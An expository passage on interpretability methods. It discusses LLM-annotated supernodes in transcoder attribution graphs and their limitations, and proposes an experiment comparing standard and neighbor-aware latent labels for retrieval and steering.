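An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for one prompt. Researchers usually simplify it by grouping latents with related meanings into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini do this grouping using the latents' labels. Their graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

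The graph for a question such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" should include a group of latents for the state, Texas. The method found the right intermediate group in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. Similar labels are useful here because the aim is to collect all the "Texas" latents in one group.

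The same approach can hide important differences between latents because it ignores each latent's layer and the token on which it fires, which Patel and colleagues list as a limitation. Two latents with the same label could end up in one group even if they play different parts in the computation. On arithmetic prompts, the group labels were too coarse to capture known structure. The main results include no measure of ambiguity between labels, so they do not show how often the grouping hides such differences.

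In one of their tests, a language model reads the description of a supernode (a group of latents) and picks which of ten latent descriptions belongs to a member of the group. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for groups from the 50 most influential latents, compared with 67 percent for groups that people had made. But the test compares labels only with other labels, so a group can score well because its labels match, even if its latents do different things.

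Anyone who claims that a model uses "a plural-noun latent" should give the model, dictionary, layer, component and latent number, the tokens on which the latent fired, and any other latents in the graph with the same label. An intervention can then show whether the claim should be about one latent or the group. If suppressing the named latent changes the answer but suppressing the others does not, the claim about that latent has good support. If only suppressing the whole group changes the answer, the claim should be about the group.

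### An experiment with two label sets

None of these studies shows whether neighbor-aware labels would help people choose latents. A direct test would use one dictionary, such as the small Gemma Scope dictionary that contains the derivatives latents. The same explainer would write a standard label and a neighbor-aware label for every latent, using the same activating texts and word limit. The test would compare four ways of choosing a latent for each query.

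| Way of choosing | Standard labels | Neighbor-aware labels |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top search result | Ordinary label search | Effect of relabeling alone |
| Choose among the top ten by activation | Effect of measurement alone | Both together |

The sample could include 300 latents that share or nearly share a label with another latent, and 100 with distinctive labels to check that relabeling does not make them harder to find. Someone who has seen neither set of labels would write the queries from texts that activate each latent. Half of the queries would name only the general concept, and half would add the relevant context. A query as vague as "plural nouns" cannot single out one latent, however the latents are labeled, so neighbor-aware labels should help mainly with queries like "plural nouns in algebra".

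Retrieval accuracy would be the share of queries for which a method chooses the latent that the query describes. If the right latent ties for first place with others, the method should get partial credit, for example a third of a point in a three-way tie. With 400 queries, if one method succeeds and the other fails on 30 percent of them, a difference in accuracy of more than about 5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

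The second outcome would be steering success. Each chosen latent would be used to steer the same prompts at the same divergence, and a judge would rate the wanted effect and the fluency. AxBench suggests that the benefit would be smaller here, because better detection did not bring better steering. A fifth method, which chooses among the top ten latents by their effect on the output, would therefore be worth adding.

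No published study appears to have run this comparison. The closest is the relabeling test by Jiang and colleagues, which used the same queries before and after relabeling but did not use neighbor-aware labels or count collisions. A study by He and colleagues compared several label sets for the same latents but did not search with them.

The comparison with activation matters most for deciding whether to relabel. If ordinary labels followed by a test on twenty texts work as well as neighbor-aware labels, relabeling would mainly benefit people who browse a dictionary without running the model. If neighbor-aware labels still help after that test, they must be putting better candidates in the top ten, which would justify relabeling for everyone who searches the dictionary.
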